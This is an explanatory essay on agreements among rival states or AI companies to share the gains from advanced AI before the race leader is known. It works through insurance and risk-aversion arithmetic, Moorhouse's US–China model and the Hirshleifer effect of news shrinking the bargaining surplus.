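# Agreeing to share the benefits of AI before anyone knows who will lead

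## What an early sharing agreement is and where the idea comes from

An early sharing agreement is a deal between rivals to divide the gains from advanced AI, made before any of them knows who will build it first. The rivals may be states, such as the United States and China, or companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Advanced AI" here means systems that could do nearly all the work humans do, including scientific research. Some writers think the first owner of such systems might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. Others expect the technology to spread too fast for that. The case for an early deal is strongest if the first group may be right, because losing the race would then be so much worse.

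Suppose two rivals have equal chances and only one can win. If they race, one ends up with almost everything and the other with almost nothing. They could instead agree beforehand that the winner will hand over half. Each rival can expect the same amount on average either way, but most people would take the certain half if the stakes were high enough to change their lives. If both rivals feel that way, the agreement makes both better off on the day they sign it. The winner will see it differently when the time comes to hand over half. Economists call judgements made before the outcome is known *ex ante* and those made afterwards *ex post*, and most of the difficulties with early sharing come from the difference between these two judgements.

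A winner could also share without any agreement, as rich countries do when they give foreign aid. But then the winner alone decides how much to give, and the record of such giving is poor. The United Nations asks developed countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded that target. Under a sharing rule, each side gives up its chance at the whole in exchange for a claim to a share. The rule can also change how rivals behave during the race, whereas a party that can only hope for the winner's generosity has about as much reason to race as before.

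### What the parties could share

Money is the simplest thing to share. A company could pay out part of its profits, or a state could pay out part of its tax revenue. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund would grow as the companies did and pay out the most when AI was disrupting the economy most. Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would promise in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, this would reduce how much firms risk by losing the AI race.

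Dennis and colleagues list two things besides money that a leader could share. The first is access to finished AI systems, either through a connection that the developer controls or as models that anyone can download. A developer can cut off the connection at any time but cannot recall a model that people have already copied. The second is the means of building AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. States could pool computing power much as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. These inputs are of little use separately, since a country with chips but no engineers cannot do much with the chips.

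Rivals might also divide control. They could give each other votes on what the strongest AI systems may do, or settle who gets which territory, including in space. This literature often discusses space because automated spacecraft might one day make it usable. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars.

The form of sharing is important when the parties are rivals. A payment makes the loser richer without giving it the winner's technology. Chips and training methods could make a party that had fallen behind competitive again, and Dennis and colleagues warn that this might draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

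Most existing discussion of "benefit sharing" is about sharing with poorer countries, not a bargain between rivals. Dennis and colleagues find three motives for it: spreading economic growth to these countries, helping them build and govern their own technology, and serving the foreign policy of the leading AI states. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a principle, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. Both are offers to third countries, and neither government proposed to share its own gains with the other.

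The foreign-policy motive is close to insurance in one respect. Dennis and colleagues argue that if a leading state credibly promised to share, another state might gain more by accepting than by entering a risky winner-takes-all contest. They also acknowledge that sharing may be unnecessary, because markets could spread AI's benefits on their own.

### Why a sure share can be worth more than a gamble

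People buy home insurance because of the same preference for certainty. Suppose a household has a $240,000 house, $10,000 in savings, and a one in a hundred chance of losing the house to fire this year. The average loss is $2,400, so an insurer with thousands of such customers can charge a little more than that and make a profit. The household will gladly pay it, because losing the house would hurt far more than a hundred times as much as losing $2,400.

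Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns each level of wealth a number for how much a person values it. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists value a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

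Suppose the household's utility is the square root of its wealth, which is $250,000 if the house stands and $10,000 after a fire, giving utilities of 500 and 100. Its expected utility without insurance is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100 = 496. A guaranteed wealth of 496², or $246,016, has the same utility, so this amount is called the household's certainty equivalent. The household would pay up to $3,984 for full cover that costs the insurer $2,400 on average, and any price between those amounts leaves both sides better off.

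*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares an early sharing agreement to insuring a house against lightning. Fin Moorhouse wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A homeowner and an insurer can improve each other's prospects only while neither knows whether lightning will strike, and nobody will sell the policy once the house has burned.

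No insurer is rich enough to cover a great power against losing an AI race, so the rivals would have to insure each other. People already do this in mutual insurance, where members pay into a common pot that covers whoever suffers a loss. Such a scheme suits an AI race unusually well because one side's loss is the other's gain. Unless the race destroys the prize, the winner will be able to compensate the loser, though it may not be willing to.

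Each rival has a certainty equivalent for racing, just as the household has one for going uninsured. If the two certainty equivalents add up to less than the total gains, the difference is the surplus. The rivals can divide it in any way that leaves each with more than its certainty equivalent.

### From the veil of ignorance to the AI race

The idea that people choose better rules when they do not know whom the rules will favour is much older than this debate. The economist John Harsanyi in 1955 and the philosopher John Rawls in 1971 asked what social arrangements people would choose if they did not know what their place in society would be. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi expected people to maximise total welfare, while Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off. Both used the veil as a thought experiment about justice, not as a description of anyone's actual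 situation.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock brought the idea closer to real bargaining in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). People who write a constitution know who they are, but not which side of future disputes they will be on, so they have a selfish reason to avoid rules that favour one class or group. Econlib, an online library of economics, compares this to sport, where players have less to quarrel over when they choose the rules of a game than when they choose the result of a particular match.

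Parties to an AI race are in much the same position as people writing a constitution. They know who they are and something of their odds, so their veil is partial. Their position is harder in one way, because an AI race might have a single result, whereas a constitution governs a long series of decisions and a citizen who loses one vote can hope to win the next.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI far beyond human ability. He advised starting collaboration early, while nobody can tell which project will build such an AI first, because as the projects near completion, the front-runner has less selfish reason to join a scheme that shares the benefits with everyone. To illustrate the value of a sure share, he pointed out that the observable universe has more than one galaxy for every person alive. He thought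 most people would rather own one galaxy outright than hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a billion galaxies.

Bostrom proposed a norm for the time being, rather than a treaty. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, he called it the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before more people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and he worried that it might speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it. But if negotiations wait until enough people care, the parties may by then have a fair idea of who is ahead.

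Bostrom also saw where the galaxy argument could fail. Some people want to be richer than everyone else, and two such people can't both get what they want, however large the prize. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible may value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, and so have no reason to insure against losing. Future wealth might also buy things that people do not tire of, such as a longer life. Even then, Bostrom guessed that most people would take 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble averages 3,000 years. That seems plausible for individuals, but it is less obvious that a government or a company would choose the same way.

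Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, raised a different doubt, that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will at some point become easy to improve quickly. Slow, incremental progress, he said, might require other arrangements.

Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn later made the link to insurance explicit by recommending an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains. They reasoned that nobody can be sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will control it. They extended the argument from wealth to power, saying that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none.

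Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, asked in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) what happens to greed when total resources grow a thousandfold. His word "Paretotopian" combines utopia with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto and describes futures in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one is worse off.

To reconstruct the arithmetic, suppose two parties start with equal holdings, and utility is the logarithm of resources, so each doubling counts the same. If total resources grow by 50%, a party that takes half of the new total has 1.5 times what it started with. A party that takes 90% has 2.7 times what it started with, and the other is left with 0.3 times. Taking 90% instead of half makes the taker's gain in utility nearly two and a half times as large. If resources grow a thousandfold, a party ends up 1,000 times richer with half, 1,800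 times richer with 90%, and 200 times richer with only 10%. Taking 90% instead of half then adds less than 9% to the taker's gain in utility. It also risks a fight, and given that risk, Drexler concludes that trying to take everything is a losing policy.

This argument would hold even for a party that already knew it would win. Abundance means that parties give up little by sharing, while uncertainty gives each side a selfish reason to promise it, and the two complement each other. Abundance does less to reduce fear or the desire for rank. Drexler (2024), in a later article also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. In the talk, he advised having draft agreements ready before governments want them, so that governments have something to turn to when events discredit their old assumptions.

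Moorhouse's paper combines uncertainty and abundance in one case, in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while both are unsure which would otherwise dominate. He argues that some gains exist only while the uncertainty does: "We make them early, or never." This challenges the common and sensible view that people should put off lasting commitments until they know more and have had time to reflect. He accepts that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them well. Of the kinds of early deal he considers in the Forethought paper, he rates resource-sharing between major powers as the most promising and the least tractable.

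### What an early agreement needs

Both parties have to be unsure of winning when they sign. A party that is certain it will win has no reason to insure against losing, so two parties that are each privately certain will not sign, even though one of them must be wrong.

The gains also have to be large enough that a share of them is worth having. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that paying every person on Earth $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. In 2017, 5% of world output was little more than $500 a person. With growth on that scale, a cautious party might well prefer a small share to a gamble on the whole.

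Finally, the winner needs a reason to share. A household can take its insurer to court, but no court can force the United States or China to keep such an agreement, and a state that can take nearly everything has little reason to worry about its reputation. The parties also cannot deposit the benefits with a neutral third party in advance, because the benefits do not exist yet.

Companies face a similar temptation to break their promises, even when much less is at stake. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. By the time Dennis and colleagues wrote, the press was reporting that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors. A broken promise can leave the other side worse off than no promise if that side had planned around the benefits. Still, as Moorhouse points out in the Forethought paper, both parties can accept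 some chance that a deal will fail if it is attractive enough.

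## How uncertainty about the winner makes sharing worth signing

Moorhouse gives a numerical example of the insurance argument in the appendix to his Forethought paper. He imagines a race in which exactly one of the United States and China gains a decisive strategic advantage. Each country has 10 arbitrary units of resources today. The winner ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. The United States wins with probability p and China with probability 1 − p. The example assumes that the two countries agree on p. In reality they may not, which would make a deal harder.

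Both countries have logarithmic utility, so they care about the order of magnitude of what they own. One unit has a utility of 0, ten units 1, and 10,000 units 4. The expected utility of racing for the United States is therefore p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0, or 4p. Its certainty equivalent is the number of units whose logarithm is 4p, which is 10^(4p). China's is 10^(4(1−p)) by the same steps. Subtracting both from the total gives the surplus:

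Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

At even odds, each country's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. Each would sign for any share above 100, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times its certainty equivalent.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its certainty equivalent | Weaker side's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
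|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

A country prefers half the total to racing as long as 4p, where p is its chance of winning, is no more than the base-10 logarithm of 5,000 (about 3.7), which holds for any p up to about 92%. The same limit applies to China's chance of winning, so an even split suits both countries whenever p is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range both can still gain, but only from an uneven split. At 99%, the stronger side would want at least 91% of the total, and the weaker side would settle for about 0.01%.

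"Both gain" means both do better than they would by racing, not necessarily better than they do today. A country with a 10% chance of winning would accept 2.5 units, a quarter of what it has now, because it would probably end up with 1 if it raced.

At p = 100%, the stronger side's certainty equivalent is the whole 10,000, so there is nothing to bargain over. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a LessWrong post that summarises Moorhouse's paper, doubts that every agent would need to make a deal in advance, because some might compensate the losers afterwards, reasoning as if they had all bought insurance. That may be right, but a country that fears losing can't count on its rival to do so.

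### How much depends on risk aversion

The most surprising number in the table is 3,981. It implies that a country with a 90% chance of taking everything would settle for 40%. This result comes from assuming logarithmic utility, and Moorhouse does not test other utility functions on the race between great powers. The figures below, which are not his, come from changing one assumption of his model at a time.

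Suppose the utility of resources is their square root, as in the earlier example of the insured house. Winning then has a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 1. At even odds the expected utility is 50.5, and the certainty equivalent is 50.5², or about 2,550 units. The surplus is about 4,900, half the earlier figure. A country with a 90% chance of winning would want at least 8,118 units. An even split suits both sides only when p is between about 30% and 70%.

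If both countries are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, the surplus disappears. Each country's certainty equivalent is its chance of winning times the prize, and the two add up to the whole prize whatever the odds, so uncertainty alone gives them no reason to sign.

Logarithmic utility is also very sensitive to how badly the loser does. If losing left a country with 0.01 units instead of 1, a side with a 90% chance of winning would accept 2,512 units instead of 3,981. Both 0.01 and 1 are close to nothing, so the result depends on how one interprets "close to nothing". A government that expects to be destroyed if it loses should give up far more of its potential winnings for a guaranteed share than one that expects to be poor and ignored.

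On the other hand, logarithmic utility may understate how quickly people lose interest in having more. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considers someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. Logarithmic utility treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people in that position would care much more about the first. If governments felt the same way about galaxies, they would want a sure share even more than Moorhouse assumes.

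### When the race itself is dangerous

Risk-neutral rivals have a reason to sign if racing could destroy the prize. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. In this adaptation of Moorhouse's model, the two certainty equivalents then add up to about 8,000 units instead of 10,000, so a deal that removed the danger would be worth about 2,000, whatever each side's odds of winning. Even a country that was sure to beat its rival would give up as much as 2,000 units to avoid the danger, so this kind of deal does not depend on uncertainty about who will win.

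When the parties are also cautious, the danger adds to the value of insurance. With square-root utility and the same 20% risk, the surplus at even odds rises from about 4,900 to about 6,700.

Several models of the AI race include a danger like this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

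The 2,000 units are available only if the deal makes the race safe, and a promise to share might not be enough to do that. In Gan's model, labs hurry partly because they want the prize and partly because others bear some of the risk. The contest for the prize accounts for 44% of the difference in danger between racing and following the common rule if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, and 65% if the chance is 75%. Sharing the prize would still leave others bearing some of the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a more optimistic result. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, an equal split entirely removes the pressure to deploy early.

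### Are states and companies cautious enough?

O'Neill (1998) objected in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that calling a state risk-averse has no meaning until someone specifies a scale whose steps are really equal, as dollars are. In his example, an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years at an unknown interest rate can be risk-seeking about the rate and risk-averse about the final sum, even though the preferences and the decision are the same. Similarly, Moorhouse's countries are very risk-averse about units of resources but exactly risk-neutral about orders of magnitude.

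Energy and land come in measurable amounts, so Moorhouse's model satisfies O'Neill's condition. But governments also want security, prestige and freedom from foreign control, and it is not clear what would count as equal increases in any of those. A government can still ask itself whether it prefers half for certain to an even chance of all or nothing, but we can't infer its answer from general claims that states are cautious.

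Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice that O'Neill discusses, suggests that whether leaders would agree to share depends on how they see their starting point. People judge gains and losses from a mental reference point, and they tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. A government that starts from what it owns today would see half of a vast future as an enormous gain, and would probably want to secure it. One that already thinks of itself as the winner would see the same half as a loss, and might gamble to avoid it.

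Cautious citizens do not guarantee a cautious government either. *Risk in International Politics* (Stone 2009) argues that representative governments invest too little in public goods that insure against risk. Inequality skews the benefits of this insurance, so the median voter wants less of it than would be best overall. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a democracy might reject a deal that was good for its citizens on average.

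Companies have another reason to be less cautious than Moorhouse's countries. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies is already protected if one of them loses, and will usually want each to maximise its expected profits. A founder whose wealth and reputation depend on one company may be more cautious. Early sharing between companies may therefore appeal more to the people who run them than to their shareholders, unless the shareholders are worried about a dangerous race.

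Some people think caution about the future is a mistake. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* considers a choice between a guaranteed future that most people would call a utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. It accepts that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia but argues that this intuition is wrong. One reason it gives is that people today regard their world as rich while treating billions of farmed animals terribly, so a future that seems excellent might fall far short of the best. A government that accepted this argument and believed that only its own values led to the best future could refuse an even split without being greedy.

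### Rivals who want to be ahead

The countries Moorhouse describes care only about how much they get, but real rivals may also care about getting more than each other. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan treats AI as a contest with a single victor. It may seem that nobody who sees AI this way would agree to share its benefits.

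Whether that is true depends on how much the country values a tie. Suppose it values only the difference between its own holdings and its rival's. Winning is worth +9,999, losing −9,999 and an even split 0. At even odds the race also averages 0, so the country has no preference between signing and racing. It will sign if it dreads being dominated more than it wants to dominate, and race if it thinks a tie is hardly better than losing.

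So wanting relative power does not rule out a deal. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes the related point that in any bargain between two states over something fixed, one can only gain what the other gives up, so all the gains are relative anyway.

Preferences of this kind do more damage to the other reasons for sharing. As Bostrom saw, abundance gives a country that values only its lead no reason to share. Such a country would also be indifferent between an even split and a catastrophe that destroyed both sides, since its lead would be zero either way. Probably no government is that single-minded, but the more a government cares about its lead, the less it will give up to make the race safe.

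Powell argues in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states care about their lead because of the situation they are in rather than a taste for being ahead. A rival's gain matters when the rival can use it to attack. On this view, a deal that protected each side from the other would also make both less concerned with their relative shares. Drexler believes such protection is possible, arguing that a country with fewer resources could still defend itself, so one side's wealth need not threaten the other. He says the question needs more work.

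The number of rivals also matters. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, showed in 1991 that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but is much less of an obstacle when there are more than two. It is therefore a bigger problem for a deal between the United States and China alone than for one among the several AI companies, or perhaps for one that included other countries.

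### How much the loser would keep

Moorhouse's surplus would be much smaller if the loser kept a substantial share. If the loser kept 1,000 of the 10,000 units, each side, with logarithmic utility and even odds, would value the gamble the same as a sure 3,000, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. If the loser kept 4,000 and the winner 6,000, the surplus would be only about 200. Moorhouse's own example of a mild contest has two people with square-root utility who each get either 100 or 25 units. Sharing gives each a sure 62.5, but they already value the gamble at 56.25, and few governments would negotiate a treaty for so small a gain.

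The AI race may be less lopsided than 10,000 against 1. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks that nuclear weapons would protect the loser. He doubts that AI could make a first strike reliable or a missile defence perfect, because nobody can test either under real conditions and the other side could respond in many ways, such as with decoys. If he is right, even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His argument is strongest for land that the rival already holds and weaker for resources that nobody owns yet, which make up nearly all of the 10,000 units.

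A country that leads in AI might get far ahead of the others without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets bigger, because more output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output. A country with over half of the world economy could then pull away from the rest, even if they traded with each other. The main obstacle is that followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent. To prevent this, the leader would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. A country could also get ahead by claiming the sun's energy in space, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. The article leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world economy could claim more than 60% of the solar system.

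Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, ran 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower, with head starts of three months to two years. The two economies converged in about 20% of the runs. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment could respond. Most of the remaining runs diverged slowly, with the leader only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. The simulated races therefore tended to end either close to a tie or with the leader almost completely dominant.

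These percentages are not forecasts. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in technology made the next advance come faster, as it would if AI improved itself. Sytsma chose the strength of this effect uniformly at random from a range in which about five-eighths of the values make a lead self-reinforcing. A range with fewer such values would have produced fewer cases of dominance. The simulations also assume that AI can fully replace human workers and that it stays under control.

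The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the contest as closer to a competition between platforms, in which several winners coexist and wide adoption matters more than the best benchmark score. If that is right, governments have much less need to insure against losing. But they will decide whether to sign based on what they believe, even if it is wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation also makes a guaranteed share valuable, so persuading governments that nobody can win outright would make them less eager to race but also give them less reason to sign.

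### Deals about the size of the total

All the deals described so far divide a total of known size. Nobody knows how much advanced AI will produce, and sharing works differently against that risk.

Moorhouse shows that two equally risk-averse parties can gain from pooling whenever their fortunes are not perfectly correlated, even if one does not lose when the other wins. But if AI disappoints, both will be poorer, and neither will have a windfall with which to compensate the other.

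They can still trade if one of them minds risk less than the other. In Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20, so each will have either 100 or 10. Pooling would change nothing, since each would still get half. Annie is risk-neutral and values her prospects at their average, 55. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he values the same prospects at only 31.6.

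They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie now gets 130 or 2, which averages 66, and Bob gets 70 or 18. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. In effect, Annie has sold Bob insurance at an average price of 11 units.

Two equally cautious countries can insure each other against losing the race, but not against the total benefits being small. The second kind of insurance works only if one country is more willing to take risks than the other, or if they need the resources in different circumstances. A farmer and a speculator differ in their willingness to take risks, so they can both gain by fixing the price of wheat before the harvest. The farmer secures a minimum income, and the speculator accepts the risk in the hope of a profit.

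An early sharing agreement between states would have to settle who bears this second risk. The winner could not keep a promise of 5,000 units if the total came to 1,000. It could in principle always keep a promise of half, but both sides would then get little if the total were small. If one government were clearly less cautious, it could guarantee the other a modest minimum in return for more than half of any very large total.

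## How news about who is ahead shrinks the gains from a deal

During an AI race, both sides will keep revising their estimates of who will win as companies release new models and governments learn what their rivals can do. Better estimates usually make it harder to agree on a deal that works as insurance, because people can insure against a loss only while they are unsure whether it will happen. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971).

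### Hirshleifer's argument

Hirshleifer imagined a community whose members all own the same amount of one good, corn. Each has 100 units now. Next year has a 60% chance of being good, in which case each will have 200 units. If it is bad, each will have 80. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the year is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

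Suppose one member secretly learns that the year will be good. Her claims to 80 units in a bad year are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she can sell them for 40 units of today's corn and use that to buy claims to 133 more units in a good year. She ends up with 333 units instead of 200. If she had learned that the year would be bad, she could have ended up with 200 units instead of 80 in the same way. She would therefore pay a lot for the forecast.

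Her gain comes at the expense of the people who bought worthless claims. If everyone hears the forecast at once, nobody will buy those claims, prices will adjust, and everyone will end up with the corn they would have had anyway. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for such a forecast.

A public forecast does harm when people face different risks. Suppose half of a group of farmers have land that does well in wet years, and the other half have land that does well in dry years. Before anyone knows the weather, they can promise each other part of their harvests so that nobody goes hungry. Once they all know it will rain, the farmers with wet-year land have no reason to promise anything. Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people would pay someone who knew the outcome to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

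Nick Bostrom calls this an "unveiling hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), because it lifts a veil of ignorance that everyone had shared. People lose something when they can no longer insure against the outcome, because insurance moves money from the lucky to the unlucky, who still need it after they learn their fate. Bostrom considers the objection that people who know their future no longer need insurance, but that would be true only if insurance did nothing more than spare them the discomfort of not knowing.

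The effect is fairly general. *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) showed that better information makes everyone worse off if the economy's total demand for insurance matches that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. Two countries with the same logarithmic utility and the same beliefs would meet this condition. But Schlee assumed competitive markets, whereas two great powers would bargain with each other.

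### What the news costs two rivals

In Moorhouse's model, two rivals with even odds compete for 10,000 units. If they sign an even split, each gets 5,000. If someone reliably announces the winner before they sign, one will get 10,000 and the other 1. Before the announcement, each values that prospect at only 100 units, so each would give up as much as 4,900 of its 5,000 units to delay the announcement until both had signed.

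Yet each government would also like to be the only one to know who will win. A government with a secret forecast could refuse the even split if it was going to win and accept if it was going to lose. With logarithmic utility, this would be worth about 7,070 units to it, as long as its rival suspected nothing. A rival that suspected a secret forecast, even wrongly, would refuse to sign, because it would expect the government to accept only if the rival was going to win everything.

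Real news about AI is less conclusive. Suppose both governments see test results that raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and that the results were equally likely to favor either side. The surplus then falls from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever side they favor.

Moorhouse shows in the Forethought paper that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds. If both sides expected tomorrow's estimate of the odds to be higher than today's, they would already have raised today's. Today's estimate must therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which makes it a martingale. The surplus is also concave in the odds, so its graph is a hump that gets steeper on the way down. A step away from the middle therefore loses more than an equal step towards the middle gains.

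Suppose one side already has an 80% chance, which makes the surplus about 8,410 units. News then moves that chance to 70% or 90%, with equal likelihood. The surplus rises to about 9,350 at 70% but falls to 6,016 at 90%, for an average of about 7,680. The news could therefore increase the surplus, but on average it reduces it. This result does not depend on Moorhouse's choice of a logarithm, because for any risk-averse country, each further rise in its chance adds more to its certainty equivalent than the last one did, which makes the surplus concave.

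But the fall in the surplus overstates the loss from waiting. The surplus falls here because racing now looks better to the favourite. The two sides still have the same 10,000 units to divide and can still sign a deal after the news.

A simpler argument shows that the rivals should sign now anyway. Suppose they plan to wait for the test results and then agree on a split. Each side can average the shares it expects to get across the possible results. The two averages add up to the whole, so the rivals could agree to exactly those shares today. A risk-averse party prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average, so both gain by not waiting.

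The table applies this argument to rivals who start with even odds and would split any later surplus equally. Before the news arrives, each side values waiting and then signing at the certainty equivalent in the last column.

| Odds after the news | Surplus | Favourite's share | Other side's share | Value of waiting to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
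| 90% and 10% | 6,016 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 95% and 5% | 3,688 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| 99% and 1% | 879 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| 100% and 0% | none | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

If the two sides wait for news that moves the odds to 90%, each loses about 413 units, or 8% of what it could have had. If they wait until the odds reach 99%, each loses 59%. So a short delay may do little damage if the news is weak, but it does a lot if the news could nearly settle the race. Both arguments assume that the two sides agree on the odds and on what the news would mean.

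### How the window closes

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), say the opportunity for a deal ends abruptly once one side has superintelligence, because that side no longer has an incentive to share power. They see a similar problem inside countries. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who see that AI is about to give them great power will resist such limits.

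In Moorhouse's model, the surplus from a deal shrinks faster as the favourite's chance of leading rises. It falls by 3,784 units as that chance goes from 50% to 90%, and by a further 5,137 over the next nine points. At 99%, the favourite demands about 91% of the total, and the small remaining surplus has to cover the cost of inspections and the risk that the favourite will break its word.

Other work on treaties suggests that a clear lead need not end negotiations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that AI chips would help to enforce. It finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values for the benefits of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If equal terms did not attract the leader, the other side could offer concessions. However, Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements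 to Limit Frontier AI* that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the two most advanced states.

A party that is behind can therefore keep a deal possible by asking for less. In Moorhouse's model, even 440 units is far better than the 1 unit the loser would probably get. But a government that expected losing to be less disastrous might prefer to keep racing, and one that was proud of its position might refuse a smaller share on principle.

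### When news does less harm

In Hirshleifer's model, news does no such harm if it arrives after people have traded, because their trades already provide for both outcomes. A family with fire insurance is still covered when the house catches fire. Similarly, rivals bound by an even split could learn the next day who was ahead, and both would keep their shares.

News can also be useful if people can act on it. Hirshleifer let his corn owners invest one unit today for a larger harvest in either a good year or a bad one, but not both. A public forecast then helps them choose the right investment, but this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021), public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks through markets. Where markets would have protected them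 better, such information is undesirable even if it is free and precise.

A country that learned early that it was falling behind might harden its defences or prepare its economy to use foreign AI. If the loser ends up with 1 unit whatever it does, as in Moorhouse's model, the warning doesn't help it. The warning would be worth much more in a milder race, but insurance would be worth less there to begin with.

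News about danger differs from news about who is ahead because the danger may threaten both sides. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The worse the states think a loss of control would be, the wider the range of conditions in which both prefer to pause. Moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also widens that range, because neither state can be sure of winning a race.

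Alarming news can therefore make a deal more valuable, as in the earlier example where a 20% risk of catastrophe raised the surplus from about 4,900 units to 6,700. But news about danger can also be reassuring. If a test were equally likely to reveal no risk or a 40% risk, the surplus would become 4,900 or about 8,160, which averages slightly less than 6,700. Learning about the danger is still useful because people can respond to it, for example by slowing down or putting more work into safety. Evidence of danger would also help if governments currently underestimate it, since it would then tend to raise their estimates.

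### News when nobody can enforce the deal

News after signing is harmless only if both sides have to keep their promises. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2020), in *Risk Sharing with Private and Public Information*, studied what happens when they don't have to. In their model, people randomly have high or low incomes, and those with high incomes help the others. Anyone may leave at any time but must then live on their own income for good, so high earners stay only because they may need help later. Each person receives two forecasts of their own future income, one that everyone can see and one that only they can see.

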